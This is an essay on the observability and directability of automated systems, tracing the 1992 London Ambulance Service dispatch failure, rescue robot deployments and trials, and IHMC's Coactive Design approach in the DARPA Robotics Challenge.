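The service covered about 6.8 million residents and took between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day. A call taker wrote the details on a pre-printed form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague collected the forms at a central point, checked for multiple calls about the same incident, and gave each form to the allocator for the north-east, north-west or south of the city. The allocator chose an ambulance, wrote it on the form and passed it on. A despatcher telephoned crews at their stations, and a radio operator called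 crews on the road. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole process.

Allocators kept track of their vehicles with a tray, the "activation box", which had a slot for each one. The tags and forms in the slots worked as a code, which McGrath (2003), in *Organisational Culture and Information Systems Implementation*, describes:

| What the allocator saw | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Tag facing backwards | The vehicle had no crew |
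| Tag facing forwards, empty slot | The crew were at their station |
| Form facing forwards in the slot | The crew were on their way to an incident |
| Form facing backwards in the slot | The crew were returning to their station |

The form went into the slot once the crew had their instructions. The allocator added later information to it, such as a request for the police, and took it out when the crew reported they were free.

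The inquiry team described this procedure but did not study what people learned from watching it, though some of that can be inferred. Each call had one form, so whoever held the form was responsible for the call. A stack of forms beside an allocator would have meant that the division was falling behind, and the tray showed how many ambulances the division had left. The allocator worked alongside a radio operator and a despatcher, and could presumably overhear them much as the shuttle controllers overheard each other. Crews could listen too. When the team recommended a replacement, it wanted instructions to go out on an open radio channel in case a nearer crew was about to become free.

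Nobody who gave evidence wanted to keep the paper system. Map books were slow, crews queued for the radio at busy times, and the staff member who looked for duplicate calls had to rely on memory. Forms travelled around the room, and call takers left their seats to ask an allocator about an ambulance when a caller rang back. The inquiry team counted both kinds of movement as inefficiencies. They did waste time, but they also let staff see how their colleagues' work was going, a benefit that does not appear in the inquiry's list.

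### What the computer took over

Under the new system, call takers typed in the details and a computerised gazetteer found the address. A radio system tracked each ambulance, and crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. The software then proposed the nearest available ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could send it without involving an allocator. In simple cases this might take less than a minute. No other British emergency service had tried to automate so much, and the design depended on almost perfect information about every vehicle.

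The service planned to introduce the whole system at once in January 1992, but the software was not ready. Over the following months, the service introduced parts of the system and kept paper alongside them. Call takers typed, printers produced the forms, and allocators still used their trays.

Many faults appeared during these months. Because of an error in a formula, the software failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Status messages arrived late or not at all when crews changed shift and overloaded the radio channels. Whenever a crew took a different vehicle from the one allocated, the computer produced an exception message that somebody had to handle manually. Control staff had printed forms and trays to refer to, so they could correct a vehicle's status and override a poor proposal.

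At seven in the morning on Monday 26 October, managers withdrew most of these aids at once. They removed the forms and trays and rearranged the room, separating the allocators from the radio operators and from the people who dealt with exception messages. They also merged the three divisions into a single operation for all of London. Staff had to use the ambulances the computer proposed, and some call takers could now send them directly. Many people worked in unfamiliar positions, away from the colleagues they were used to solving problems with.

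The software itself stayed the same. The inquiry found that it worked in the same way before and during the two days of failure.

### The failure of 26 and 27 October

The morning began quietly, and staff coped with the errors. As calls increased, the computer's records of where ambulances were and what they were doing became less accurate. Some crews pressed the wrong button or none, some messages were lost in radio black spots, and some position reports were wrong.

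Under the old arrangement, a conversation would have exposed many of these errors. If a radio operator tried to send a crew to Hackney and they replied that they were still at a hospital in Tooting, the operator could tell the allocator, who would turn the form round in its slot or choose another crew. On 26 October the instruction was to keep voice communication to a minimum. Even if an operator heard where a crew really was, the allocator now sat elsewhere and had no tray to compare with the screen.

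Because its records were wrong, the computer sent several vehicles to one incident, or sent a distant ambulance when a closer one was free. Under the paper system, an allocator about to send a second crew to an address might have recognised the address from a form already in the tray. A nearer crew who heard a distant one get the job could have offered to take it. Either way, a short radio message would have corrected the mistake. More instructions than before reached crews through their terminals that day, but the inquiry team concluded that the lack of voice contact cancelled out the benefit, because nobody corrected the instructions that were wrong.

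Calls that staff had already dealt with then began to reappear. Each vehicle's status was supposed to go through amber, red and green in order. If a crew's reports did not follow that sequence, the computer put the incident back on the list of incidents awaiting attention. The list that allocators saw therefore mixed calls that had an ambulance with calls that had none. The paper system had kept them apart, because the form for a call with an ambulance was in a vehicle's slot and the form for a call without one was still on somebody's desk.

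Exception messages multiplied at the same time. The computer did not sort them by urgency, and messages that nobody dealt with generated more. The computer slowed as the queue grew. Older messages scrolled off the top of the screen, and staff forgot or never saw them. At one stage new incidents appeared so fast that allocators lost time trying to stop the list from moving. A neglected paper form would have stayed on the desk, where its owner or a passing colleague could pick it up. The inquiry team thought that staff would arguably have missed fewer messages on paper. Somebody eventually cleared the whole exception queue to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

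Allocation slowed for other reasons too. The software needed more time to compare ambulances that were further away, so it became slower as nearby ones ran out. When an allocator selected a vehicle on the screen, nobody else could use it until the allocator had finished. One allocator reportedly kept assigning ambulances without sending them. With paper forms, a despatcher waiting for them at the next desk would probably have asked where they were.

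Callers rang back to ask what had happened to their ambulance. There were too few call takers to answer both them and new callers, and calls came to ring for an average of about ten minutes before anyone answered. The computer was supposed to remove inefficiencies of the paper system, including call takers walking over to the allocator when someone rang back. In those conversations, the call taker found out whether an ambulance was coming, and the allocator found out that a patient was still waiting.

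Crews arrived late, faced angry relatives and lost patience with the system. Some may then have pressed their buttons in the wrong order or taken a different vehicle, making the computer's records even less accurate.

On 28 October the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the failures, according to Hansard (1992), the official record of debates. The inquiry found no sign of exceptional demand. The service carried fewer emergency patients on each of the two days than its daily average for October. Most of the apparent surge in calls came from extra repeat calls caused by the failure. After the inquiry team adjusted for them, the number of calls was only 6 per cent above average.

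There is no established death toll from the breakdown, and the published figures should not be treated as one. Press reports at the time suggested that up to 20 people had died because of it, and a trade union blamed the computer for deaths. Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009) says that up to 30 people "reportedly" died. The inquiry team said that only a coroner's court could determine whether a delay had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991, and in none of them had they concluded that the service was to blame for a patient's death. This does not prove that the delays harmed nobody, and the inquiry team acknowledged the distress they caused.

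### Faulty software, haste and lost cues

The inquiry report contains many other explanations. Staff and suppliers had logged 1,513 problems with the system by 26 October, and 81 were still open. Under the service's own categories, two of the open problems were severe enough to make the system unfit for use until fixed. One was an error in decoding the status that crews sent from their vehicles. Nobody had tested the complete system under full load or with deliberately faulty data.

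Much of this happened because the project was rushed. The service signed the software contract in August 1991 and wanted the whole system working by 8 January 1992, although consultants had told its chief executive to allow 19 months even for a ready-made package. Many staff were trained so early that they had forgotten part of what they learned by the time they needed it. Control staff and ambulance crews trained separately, so neither group fully understood what the other depended on.

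The control room had also lost many of its most experienced people. A manager told McGrath that "somewhere like 800 years of experience" had left at the end of 1991, after a reorganisation. This makes the effect of the missing paper harder to judge, because a tray or an overheard remark is most useful to someone who knows what is normal. Managers blamed crews for deliberately misusing the equipment. The inquiry team found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought it could have been at most one of many factors.

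Most of these causes explain why the computer's records were wrong, but not why the errors overwhelmed the room on 26 October when staff had managed similar ones for months. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the rate of errors and the staff's capacity to correct them could both matter. Suppose 40 vehicle records go wrong each hour, and staff who have trays and work next to the radio operators can correct up to 50, so errors do not accumulate. If the new arrangement lets them correct only 30, the number of wrong records grows by ten an hour and reaches 80 after eight hours, more than a quarter of the service's 305 emergency ambulances. In the real control room the growth would have been faster, because errors generated further errors.

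In this example, software that produced only 25 errors an hour would also have prevented the collapse. The faults and the loss of the means to correct them each made the other more dangerous, so it makes little sense to assign lost observability a fixed percentage of the blame.

The same software ran with and without paper, which allows a rough comparison. In the months before 26 October, it ran with paper and had mixed results. From the afternoon of 27 October until the early hours of 4 November, it ran with printed forms again, and the inquiry judged that it worked reasonably well. Poor programming and inadequate testing were present throughout, so they alone cannot explain the difference. The inquiry team took a similar view, saying that the changes in the control room had made it "extremely difficult for staff to intervene and correct the system".

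The comparison has serious weaknesses. Managers changed many things on the same morning, only some of which concerned what people could see or hear. Requiring staff to use the computer's proposals reduced directability, since an allocator who spotted a bad proposal had less freedom to replace it. It also exposed patients to faults in the allocation software that allocators could previously filter out, although the inquiry team believed most bad allocations came from wrong vehicle data. Working across all of London gave each allocator far more to follow, and the inquiry team doubted people could control an area larger than a division. After the failure, the service also put extra call takers on every shift, which would have shortened the queues with or without paper.

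Lost observability is therefore a good explanation of how the failure spread, but not of how it began. It probably mattered a great deal, but the evidence is not enough to separate its effect from that of the loss of control over allocations or the change to a single London-wide operation.

The computer failed again on 4 November, in a different way. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little server memory each time the system sent out a vehicle. Shortly after two in the morning, the memory ran out and the screens froze. The backup server did not take over because nobody had set it up to work with the printers. Staff listened to the recordings of recent calls to make sure they had missed none, then went back to handwritten forms and the radio.

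This was a more complete technical failure than the one in October, when the computer never stopped, but it caused little disruption. It helped a great deal that the failure came at a quiet hour. It also helped that everyone could see the system had stopped, so they knew at once that they had to take over, whereas on 26 October the screens had kept showing plausible ambulance positions.

### A slower replacement

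The inquiry team still wanted a computer system, but introduced in stages that might take up to four years. In the first stage, call takers would use the computer and printers would produce a form for the allocators, which the team admitted might look primitive. In the second, allocators would get one screen showing incidents and another showing a map of the vehicles. The map would replace the trays only once it had proved reliable, and people would still choose the ambulances. The computer would begin to propose vehicles only in the third stage, at first as suggestions to an allocator. Call takers would be able to send ambulances themselves only when everyone trusted the proposals.

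During the slow recovery, according to McGrath's *The Golden Circle*, the health authority took direct control of the service, appointed new senior managers and provided an extra £14.8 million. The control room continued to work by hand until January 1996, and people carried the forms because the conveyor belt was gone.

Using paper in the meantime did not guarantee a good service. In June 1994 Nasima Begum, an eleven-year-old with a kidney condition, died after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. A second inquiry found that demand had been unusually high that day, but also criticised the management, the distribution of staff and the almost complete lack of modern technology. Paper forms gave staff clear cues about who was doing what, but could not make up for ambulances in the wrong places or shifts that changed at the wrong time.

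Development of the next system began in April 1995, and the service introduced it in 1996 in a new control room. It was called CTAK, short for "call taking", which was the first function the service computerised. Staff had found call taking the most useful part of the 1992 system and had kept using it after the October failure. The service added other functions later, whereas in 1992 it had tried to automate call taking, allocation and despatch together. The new system and control room won an award from the British Computer Society in 1997. The service also had new managers, more money and more time, so the new system's success is only modest evidence for the value of keeping human allocators and their cues during the change.

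When CTAK itself crashed in 2009, staff wrote calls on paper and passed them to crews by radio. The service said in a statement quoted by Digital Health that no calls were lost. In June 2011, the service tried to replace CTAK with CommandPoint. Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012) reports that the switch caused so many problems that the control room worked on paper until it could turn CTAK back on. Before trying again in March 2012, the service ran three tests in which staff handled real emergency calls through CommandPoint.

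## Search and rescue robots in the field

The operator of a rescue robot starts without the sights and sounds that staff in the London control room lost, because the robot is inside a collapsed building or a smoke-filled tunnel and the operator is outside. In deployments and field trials between 2001 and 2011, responders used robots to look into places they could not safely reach. But driving took so much attention that an operator could drive past a victim directly in front of the camera. When a European project built a robot that could do some of the driving itself, the firefighters who tried it took back control a few metres into the tunnel.

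### The view from inside the rubble

Robots that fit into rubble range in size from a shoebox to a carry-on suitcase. Robin Murphy, a computer scientist who took robots to the World Trade Center in September 2001, compares operating one to thinking like a ferret or a meerkat. She makes the comparison in *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), an article from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR).

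Part of the difficulty is that the robot's camera is close to the ground. If a block 20 centimetres high lies two metres ahead on a flat floor, a person whose eyes are 160 centimetres above the floor misses only the 29 centimetres of floor just behind it. A camera 10 centimetres above the floor shows none of the floor behind the block. The operator has to drive around the block to see what is there, and by then the camera no longer shows where the robot came from. Rubble also makes a partial view harder to interpret. In an intact building, people can use a door frame to judge where the floor and the corridor are likely to be, but in a collapsed building those parts have separated.

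A person climbing over debris feels a slab tilt and hears gravel slide. Many rescue robots carry a microphone so that responders can listen for survivors, but the operator feels none of the forces on the machine. If the picture stops changing while the operator is still pushing the joystick forward, the tracks may be slipping, the robot may be resting on its belly, its cable may be caught, or the video may have frozen. Someone beside the robot could see the cause at a glance, but the operator has to test the possibilities one by one.

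The cable, or tether, partly makes up for this. CRASAR recommends tethered robots for collapsed buildings because a cable avoids radio and battery problems and lets a crew lower the robot from above. A second crew member, the tether manager, handles the cable and helps the operator. The manager can presumably feel when the cable goes tight or slack, which gives the crew some information about the robot's movement without the camera.

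### The World Trade Center, 2001

Murphy describes the World Trade Center response as the first reported use of robots for search and rescue. Crews from the New York fire department and from task forces in four other states used them from shortly after midnight on 12 September until 21 September. Only three of the models brought to the site went into the rubble in that period. City engineers then used robots to inspect the site's underground retaining wall until 2 October, when the last one wore out.

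The robots went two to three times as far into the rubble as cameras on poles, the nearest comparable tool. According to AAAI (2002), an AI research association, the robots found about ten sets of human remains. They found no survivors, but neither did anyone else during that time. Murphy considers the deployment a success because the robots outperformed existing tools and professional responders accepted and used them. She is not a neutral judge, but the robots' greater reach is hard to dispute.

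The deployment also contradicted two assumptions that robot developers had made. They had expected people to send a rescue robot on a task and have it return with the result. They had also assumed that operators drove robots remotely only because nobody had yet written the software to replace them. In New York, responders wanted to watch the camera feed live so that they could interrupt and change the plan when they noticed something. Murphy concluded that responders prefer remote control for almost every response task, including those for drones and boats.

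A robot that searched alone and returned with a list of finds would have given responders no chance to direct it while it was still beside a possible find, when their knowledge of buildings and bodies is most useful. In the terms used for joint activity, the live picture provided observability and the joystick provided directability. Developers had planned to remove both, much as the London Ambulance Service removed the paper forms and the allocators' freedom to choose an ambulance.

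Murphy's group already had reasons to doubt the other assumption, that one person could easily operate a robot and the real challenge would be having one person control several. Before September 2001, her student Jenn Casper documented that a single operator could not drive and look at the same time, during exercises with a Florida task force in buildings being demolished. Operators could steer through the rubble, but they could also drive past a victim in front of the robot.

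### What a second person adds

Murphy and Jennifer Burke, a psychologist in the same group, spent the following years studying how crews interpret what the camera shows. *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2004 paper by Burke, Murphy and colleagues, describes their method. The researchers filmed the robot's view and the operator simultaneously and, when conditions allowed, also filmed the operator's hands and the robot from outside. Trained raters then coded each remark by speaker, listener, subject, grammatical form and purpose.

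Four subjects in the coding scheme concern situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening nearby and what will happen next. Crews have to work out aloud the robot's condition, its position and orientation, its surroundings, and how the current picture relates to something they saw or knew earlier. A flight crew can read the first two from instruments, but a rescue crew may have to infer them from a tilted picture of concrete. Raters could also code a remark's purpose as expressing doubt or disorientation.

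In a study of 28 operators, those with better situation awareness performed better. Operators who talked more with teammates about the task had higher awareness ratings and found the victim more often. The talk may not have caused the success, since an operator who understands the picture has more to say about it. The result still fits Casper's observation, because a teammate who is not steering can attend to the picture.

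The best-known number from this research comes from *Up from the Rubble*, which draws on three real responses and nine realistic exercises. According to its abstract, two operators working together are nine times more likely to find a victim than one. The abstract does not give the number of searches behind this comparison or specify whether "nine times" refers to probabilities or odds. If it refers to probabilities, lone operators found the victim in at most one search in nine, but if it refers to odds, they could have found the victim in half of their searches and pairs in nine out of ten.

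The source of the ninefold figure is also unclear. Murphy attributes it to Burke's doctoral thesis, but the experiment described in Burke's *RSVP* (2006) used only pairs, so it could not directly compare one operator with two. If the figure came from a small sample, it could also be very unstable. In a hypothetical study where lone operators found a victim in one of 14 searches and pairs did so in nine of 14, one more success by a lone operator would cut the ratio from nine to four and a half. The available evidence supports using a second person, but it does not support planning staffing around a ninefold benefit.

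Burke's experiment tested what happens when both members of a pair can see the robot's view. Fifty members of rescue task forces, working in 25 pairs, searched rubble for mannequins during exercises in California in 2004 and New Jersey in 2005. Each pair worked with and without a shared view, and the experiment also compared partners in the same place with partners in different places.

Sharing the robot's view predicted how many victims a pair found, though the result was only just at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). Whether the partners were together made no significant difference. Burke and Murphy (2007), in *RSVP*, treat the robot's picture as a source of common ground, because a remark like "what's that on the left?" makes sense only to someone who can see the same thing.

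If the shared view improved results by giving partners a common understanding, pairs who had it should also have drawn better joint maps of the search, but they did not. Separated pairs drew richer maps than pairs who were together, contrary to what Burke expected, perhaps because people who cannot point have to describe places more carefully. The results also differed between the two sites, which makes the experiment weaker evidence than 25 pairs would otherwise provide.

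*Up from the Rubble* concludes that building situation awareness, not navigation, is the main bottleneck in robot autonomy. It recommends treating the robot as a source of information for a team of experts. That approach favours a reliable video link and a second screen over better driving software. Coordination also takes up a second person, a trained responder who could be working elsewhere.

### Firefighters and the NIFTi robot

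The European Union's NIFTi project tried to reduce the operator's work by making the robot more autonomous. Fire services in Dortmund and Italy helped set its requirements and took part in three sets of trials in 2011. Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues describe the trials in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*.

In January, firefighters in Dortmund remotely drove a robot around a large garage containing crashed cars, a motorcycle and debris. Three people attempted a 15-minute search with the project's own touchscreen, and two ended early, after 10 and 13 minutes. Users spent about half their time navigating and a third of the remaining time looking for a way through, which would leave about five minutes of a full run for everything else.

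Even so, they placed most objects within a metre of their true position on sketch maps they drew during the task. They were also content with dim, heavily compressed video that sometimes refreshed too slowly for safe driving. A restricted view can therefore be enough to map a garage accurately and still demand a great deal of effort. The developers responded by adding a scale model of the robot to the on-screen map, offering more views of the map, and letting users give spoken commands. They also decided to build more autonomous behaviour.

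The July exercises in Dortmund again used remotely controlled robots, this time to study how people in a larger team communicated. In 45-minute missions, crews explored several sites, including a residential building that was supposedly on fire. The ground robot's operator and the mission commander sat in a control post, while a drone pilot and two safety directors worked near the robots. Over the radio, the commander mostly passed on what the team had found. The ground robot's operator announced what the robot would do next, for example "we are going to look under the staircase".

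The operator's announcements let the rest of the team predict the robot's movements. The operator knew the plan because he or she was driving. If software drives instead, the operator can announce the next move only if the system shows it. The developers also noticed that an autonomous robot would have to fit into a team whose members depended on strict roles and radio rules. Under pressure, teams without such rules got orders from several people at once and lost their shared understanding of the situation.

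In December the project tested an autonomous robot in a real tunnel at an Italian fire service training area. The accident scene was 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, with wrecked vehicles, pallets, barrels and smoke. Kruijff (2012), in *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams*, reports that seven people took turns operating the ground robot. They worked from a command post with a mission commander, and each had about 40 minutes to explore.

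The operator could send the robot to a point by choosing it on the screen or naming it aloud, give small commands such as "go left", or drive it manually. A person interpreted the spoken commands in place of speech recognition software, so software errors in recognizing speech cannot explain what followed. The operator had camera images and maps, and the robot's spoken messages reported what it had detected, whether an action was possible and when the action had started.

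All seven operators began with the more autonomous mode but took back control about five metres into the tunnel, where the route became harder and many more objects came into view. Some went back to small commands and others to manual driving. Too often, the robot had failed to complete an action or stopped partway through without adequate feedback about the reason. Without an explanation, an operator can't tell whether the robot is still calculating a route, has met an obstacle or has aborted the action. The operators rated their own mental workload as average, but Kruijff found signs of frustration and stress in other observations. He attributes part of this to technical failures and a significant part to things that were unclear to the users.

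The developers concluded that an operator who doesn't know what to expect from a robot is unlikely to let it act alone, however capable it is. A colleague told them of a similar experience with robots at the Fukushima nuclear plant. The conclusion is plausible, but the trial does not establish it. The autonomous driving was slow and sometimes failed, and the route became difficult at the point where people took over. Firefighters who understood the robot perfectly might still have decided to drive because they could do it better.

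Separating these explanations would have required the project to give some operators clear reasons for each stop and others none, with the same robot making the same mistakes. Kruijff and colleagues planned related work to compare how technical failures affect people's view of the robot with how explanations of those failures affect it. A good explanation might also show people that the robot cannot handle the ground ahead and lead them to use the autonomy less, which would be better than acceptance for its own sake.

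After the December trial, the developers wrote that an operator should be able to see what the robot has detected, what it is doing and why, and what it plans to do next. They thought it even more important to show why the robot cannot carry out an action or has failed at one. The spoken messages had told operators that an action was possible and had begun, but this was much less useful once the action stopped halfway, a problem the developers did not claim to have solved.

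They also tried to make the robot's movements easier to anticipate. *Designing Intelligent Robots for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue* (Kruijff, Colas and colleagues) explains how the robot chooses where to look into a car from. The software recognises the car, looks up where the windows are on that type of car, and works out which positions could give the camera a clear view of a face. It then checks those positions against the map. If an operator says "go to the car", the robot heads for one of these positions rather than the centre of the car.

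Firefighters use similar positions. Three operators analysed from the January trial each spent between 65 and 98 per cent of their observation time in the areas the method would have chosen. A robot that goes where a firefighter would go is easier to predict without any extra display. The method does not help when the robot stops short of the car, the kind of event that troubled operators in December.

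### Why the planned autonomy falls short

David Woods and three colleagues described this pattern in 2004 and named it "(Robin) Murphy's Law", a pun on the rule that whatever can go wrong will. As Kruijff and colleagues quote it, any deployment of robots "will fall short of the target level of autonomy", which creates or worsens a shortage of ways for the robot to coordinate with the people who have the problem to solve.

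The second part follows from how developers plan. Suppose they intend a robot to cross a 25-metre tunnel alone. Its operator then needs a way to choose the destination and a message when the robot arrives. If the robot manages only the first five metres, the operator also needs to know why it stopped, what the ground is like under its tracks, what it has already tried and how to help it past the obstacle. The developers had no reason to build displays and controls for this, because they assumed that nobody would need them. The operator must then do unexpected work with tools designed for a different job.

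The NIFTi trial only partly fits the claim. The robot fell short of its intended autonomy and gave poor feedback when it did, so observability was weak. But directability was adequate, because the developers had provided several levels of control that let operators take over without difficulty. Taking over still returned operators to the demanding work that the autonomy was supposed to spare them.

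Crews controlled the robots at the World Trade Center remotely, so the robots did not fall short of any autonomy target set for that deployment. The claim that any deployment will fall short of its autonomy target fits researchers' expectations better than it fits those robots. It is also hard to test because developers choose the target, and a robot that misses an ambitious target can be much more capable than one that meets a modest target. The claim is most useful as advice to design for handovers from the start, including unplanned ones.

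### Evidence that autonomy can help

Rescue robots still had little autonomy in 2015. In *human robot teaming in urban search and rescue*, Cooke (2015) described them as "little more than remotely controlled cameras", although the eventual goal was a trusted teammate. The next year, Murphy counted 49 disasters in 17 countries where responders had used robots since the 2001 World Trade Center deployment. Responders used ground robots in 24 of these disasters, and in most of those 24 they used models from the 2001 deployment (the Inuktun, the Packbot and the Talon).

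Responders found newer robots easier to use. CRASAR gave a floating lifeguard robot called EMILY to the Greek coast guard on the island of Lesvos on 14 January 2016. The crew finished training on 17 January and took the robot on patrol that afternoon. Earlier rescue robots had required operators with days or weeks of training, so CRASAR had sent its own experts with them. Greater autonomy does not explain the change, since Murphy's students were still designing the artificial intelligence for EMILY. These accounts are all at least ten years old and do not establish how well the 2004 claim fits the robots responders use today.

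The most direct evidence for autonomy comes from *I call shotgun!* (2004), which compared two ways for novice operators to share control of a search robot. Either the operator drove and the robot stepped in to help, or the robot drove and the operator stepped in. Performance was better when the robot drove, and best when the operator concentrated on the search and gave only occasional directions.

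This result is compatible with that of the December trial, although they seem to conflict. When autonomous driving works, it frees the operator to look at the picture, which addresses the problem Casper documented. In the Italian tunnel it often did not work, and professional firefighters may also have been more confident in their own judgement than novices would be. The 2004 result is also consistent with what responders wanted in New York, because an operator who gives occasional directions can still watch the live picture and send the robot to look at something unexpected. Such an operator needs an explanation from the system mainly when the robot stops.

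## The DARPA Robotics Challenge and design for interdependence

From 2013 to 2015 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for robots that could work in a disaster area. Rescue robots of the previous decade had mostly driven into rubble and sent back pictures. In the challenge, robots had to walk over debris, open a door, turn a valve and drive a car, while their operators sat out of sight with a deliberately poor connection. One team planned its software using a written procedure for working out what the operator and the robot needed to know about each other. The team won the opening round and published a detailed account of what it built using the procedure.

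### Disaster tasks on a poor connection

The opening round, in June 2013, took place entirely in simulation. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes it from the winning team's side. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified, and each controlled the same simulated robot, Atlas, a humanoid with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. In one task the robot had to cross mud, hills and debris. In another it had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and open a valve. In the third it had to get into a car, drive along a road with obstacles and get out. Teams attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes for each, and did not know beforehand where things would be. DARPA delayed all communication by at least half a second and rewarded teams that sent less data.

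Two rounds with real robots followed, the Trials in December 2013 and the Finals in June 2015. Some teams used an Atlas robot provided by DARPA, and others built their own. The official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017), describes eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, walking through a door, cutting a wall with a drill and climbing stairs. During some tasks, DARPA degraded the connection, so camera images and three-dimensional scans reached the operators less often.

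DARPA limited the data to encourage autonomy, since a robot that waits for instructions at every step makes little progress over a bad link. The limits also deprived operators of the continuous live picture that responders at the World Trade Center had relied on, so they had to learn what they needed to know about the robot from the data that got through.

### How Coactive Design works

The winning team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who co-wrote the team's paper, had helped write the ten challenges for making automation a "team player". Those challenges describe a good machine teammate but offer programmers little guidance on what to build. Johnson and colleagues developed Coactive Design to provide that guidance.

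Engineers usually divide a task into parts and give each part to either the person or the machine. Johnson and colleagues object that the better choice can change with the situation, and that many steps go best when both contribute. A designer who uses their method therefore considers, for each step, who could do it and who could help:

1. Break the task into steps and smaller steps.
2. List the capacities each step needs, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources (such as time or battery charge) that someone must have to do it competently.
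3. List the ways the team could share the step, for example with the robot performing and the person supporting, or the other way round.
4. Rate everyone's capacity to perform or support with one of four colours.
5. Decide which kinds of help the system will support, and derive what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Build something that meets those needs, then check how it affects the rest of the table.

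The same colour means something different for the performer and for a helper:

| Colour | Performer | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Can supply what the performer lacks |
| Red | Has no capacity for it | Cannot help |

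In joint activity terms, an orange helper marks a hard dependency, and a yellow or green helper marks a soft one. A designer who only wanted the task to be possible could address just the orange cells. Johnson and colleagues think the main difference between good and great teams is how they handle soft dependencies.

They use a robot from the roboticist Terry Fong's 2001 thesis to show how a requirement follows from the ratings. The robot could steer round obstacles, but it could not always tell whether an obstacle was passable, so its rating for that step is yellow. A person with a picture of the obstacle could improve the judgement. To use this help, the designer must let the person see the obstacle (observability) and let the person's answer change where the robot goes (directability). The robot must also reliably ask before it drives on, so that the person can plan around its questions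 (predictability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that displayed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

The final check is necessary because a remedy can create new needs. For example, a guide dog helps a blind person avoid obstacles, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

Johnson and colleagues aim for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the chosen relationships, and they warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. But their procedure has no step for estimating how much coordination effort a new display would add. They acknowledge that the paper does not directly address this problem, which is the last of the ten challenges.

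### Picking up the hose

The paper works through the first part of the hose task, in which the robot had to walk up to a hose on a table, grasp it and lift it. Four of the capacities involved show how differently the ratings can turn out:

| What the step needed | Robot | Operator | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance while walking | The only one who could do it | Could add little because of the delay | Put much of its effort into reliable walking software |
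| Recognising the hose | Could not | Easy, from the video | Let the operator mark the hose for the robot |
| Positioning the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either do it with the other's help |
| Checking the grasp | Could not | Could, from a suitable angle | Gave the operator a view from any side |

The team could have written software to recognise the hose, but it had only nine months to prepare and thought such software would never be as reliable as the operator, so it spent the time on other work.

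Positioning the hand was the most complicated case, because both parties were rated yellow as performers and as helpers. To command an arm over a slow link, the operator needs to know where it can reach. The software calculates which joint angles would bring the hand to a chosen place, but for some places no such angles exist, and a person can't easily see this from a camera image. Without further help, the operator would send a command, wait, and then find that the hand had not reached its target.

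The team drew a set of virtual arms in a three-dimensional model of the scene. The operator dragged a virtual hand to the desired position, and the software showed the posture the real arm would adopt. The virtual arm was green if the robot could reach the position and red if it could not. The operator could adjust it until the result looked right before sending the command. The virtual arm made the real arm's limits observable and its next movement predictable, and dragging the hand was much easier than setting six joints one at a time.

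In the five hose runs, the operator used the virtual arms for 99 per cent of arm commands. The rest used the old control of individual joints, which the team had kept, and Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five runs would have failed without it. A designer who looked only at how often operators used each control would have removed the joint control.

The marker for the hose was also a virtual object. The operator laid it over the hose in the picture, and the robot's software used the marker's position to plan where the robot should stand. As the robot moved, errors built up in its estimate of its own position, and the marker slid away from the real hose on the screen. The operator dragged it back 34 times. Nobody had to design an alarm for a poor position estimate or choose its threshold, because the operator could see the mismatch in the picture they were already using.

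The team learned most from its attempt to fully automate the grasp and lift. It recorded a successful sequence of movements and played it back as a script. This failed repeatedly because, as the table showed, the robot could not check its own grasp and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either. The next version ran the script one step at a time and displayed each movement before the robot made it. The operator could now see a mistake coming but could only abort the script and record a new one. In the version the team took to the competition, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

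The operator used about ten scripts in each hose run, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused nine times per run to check progress and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the operator recovered each time by trying again or doing the step another way.

A rough calculation shows how valuable those recoveries were. If each script fails 16 per cent of the time and a run needs ten of them, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.84^10, or about 17 per cent. The real failures were probably not independent, and perhaps not every script was essential, but a system with scripts this reliable and no means of recovery would probably still have failed most of its runs.

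### First in simulation, second with real robots

IHMC scored 52 of a possible 60 points in the virtual round, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. Johnson and colleagues attribute the result to their system's ability to recover from trouble. Once, the car left the road and jolted the robot out of position, so the robot could no longer select reverse gear automatically. The operator could see why and engaged reverse another way. The published scores fit this account, since IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as Worcester's. Three of the nine teams in the final results used less data than IHMC, and two worked faster. The team had knowingly accepted a penalty for data use so that the operator and robot could cooperate more closely.

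IHMC then finished second in both the Trials and the Finals. Its robot completed all eight tasks at the Finals in about 50 minutes. The winner, a team from the South Korean institute KAIST, finished about six minutes faster with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels.

These results cannot isolate the effect of Coactive Design. Every team in the virtual round had the same robot, which rules out better hardware as an explanation, but the teams still differed in programming skill, practice and luck. In the physical rounds, the robots differed too. IHMC's work on walking software would also have helped it with any operator interface.

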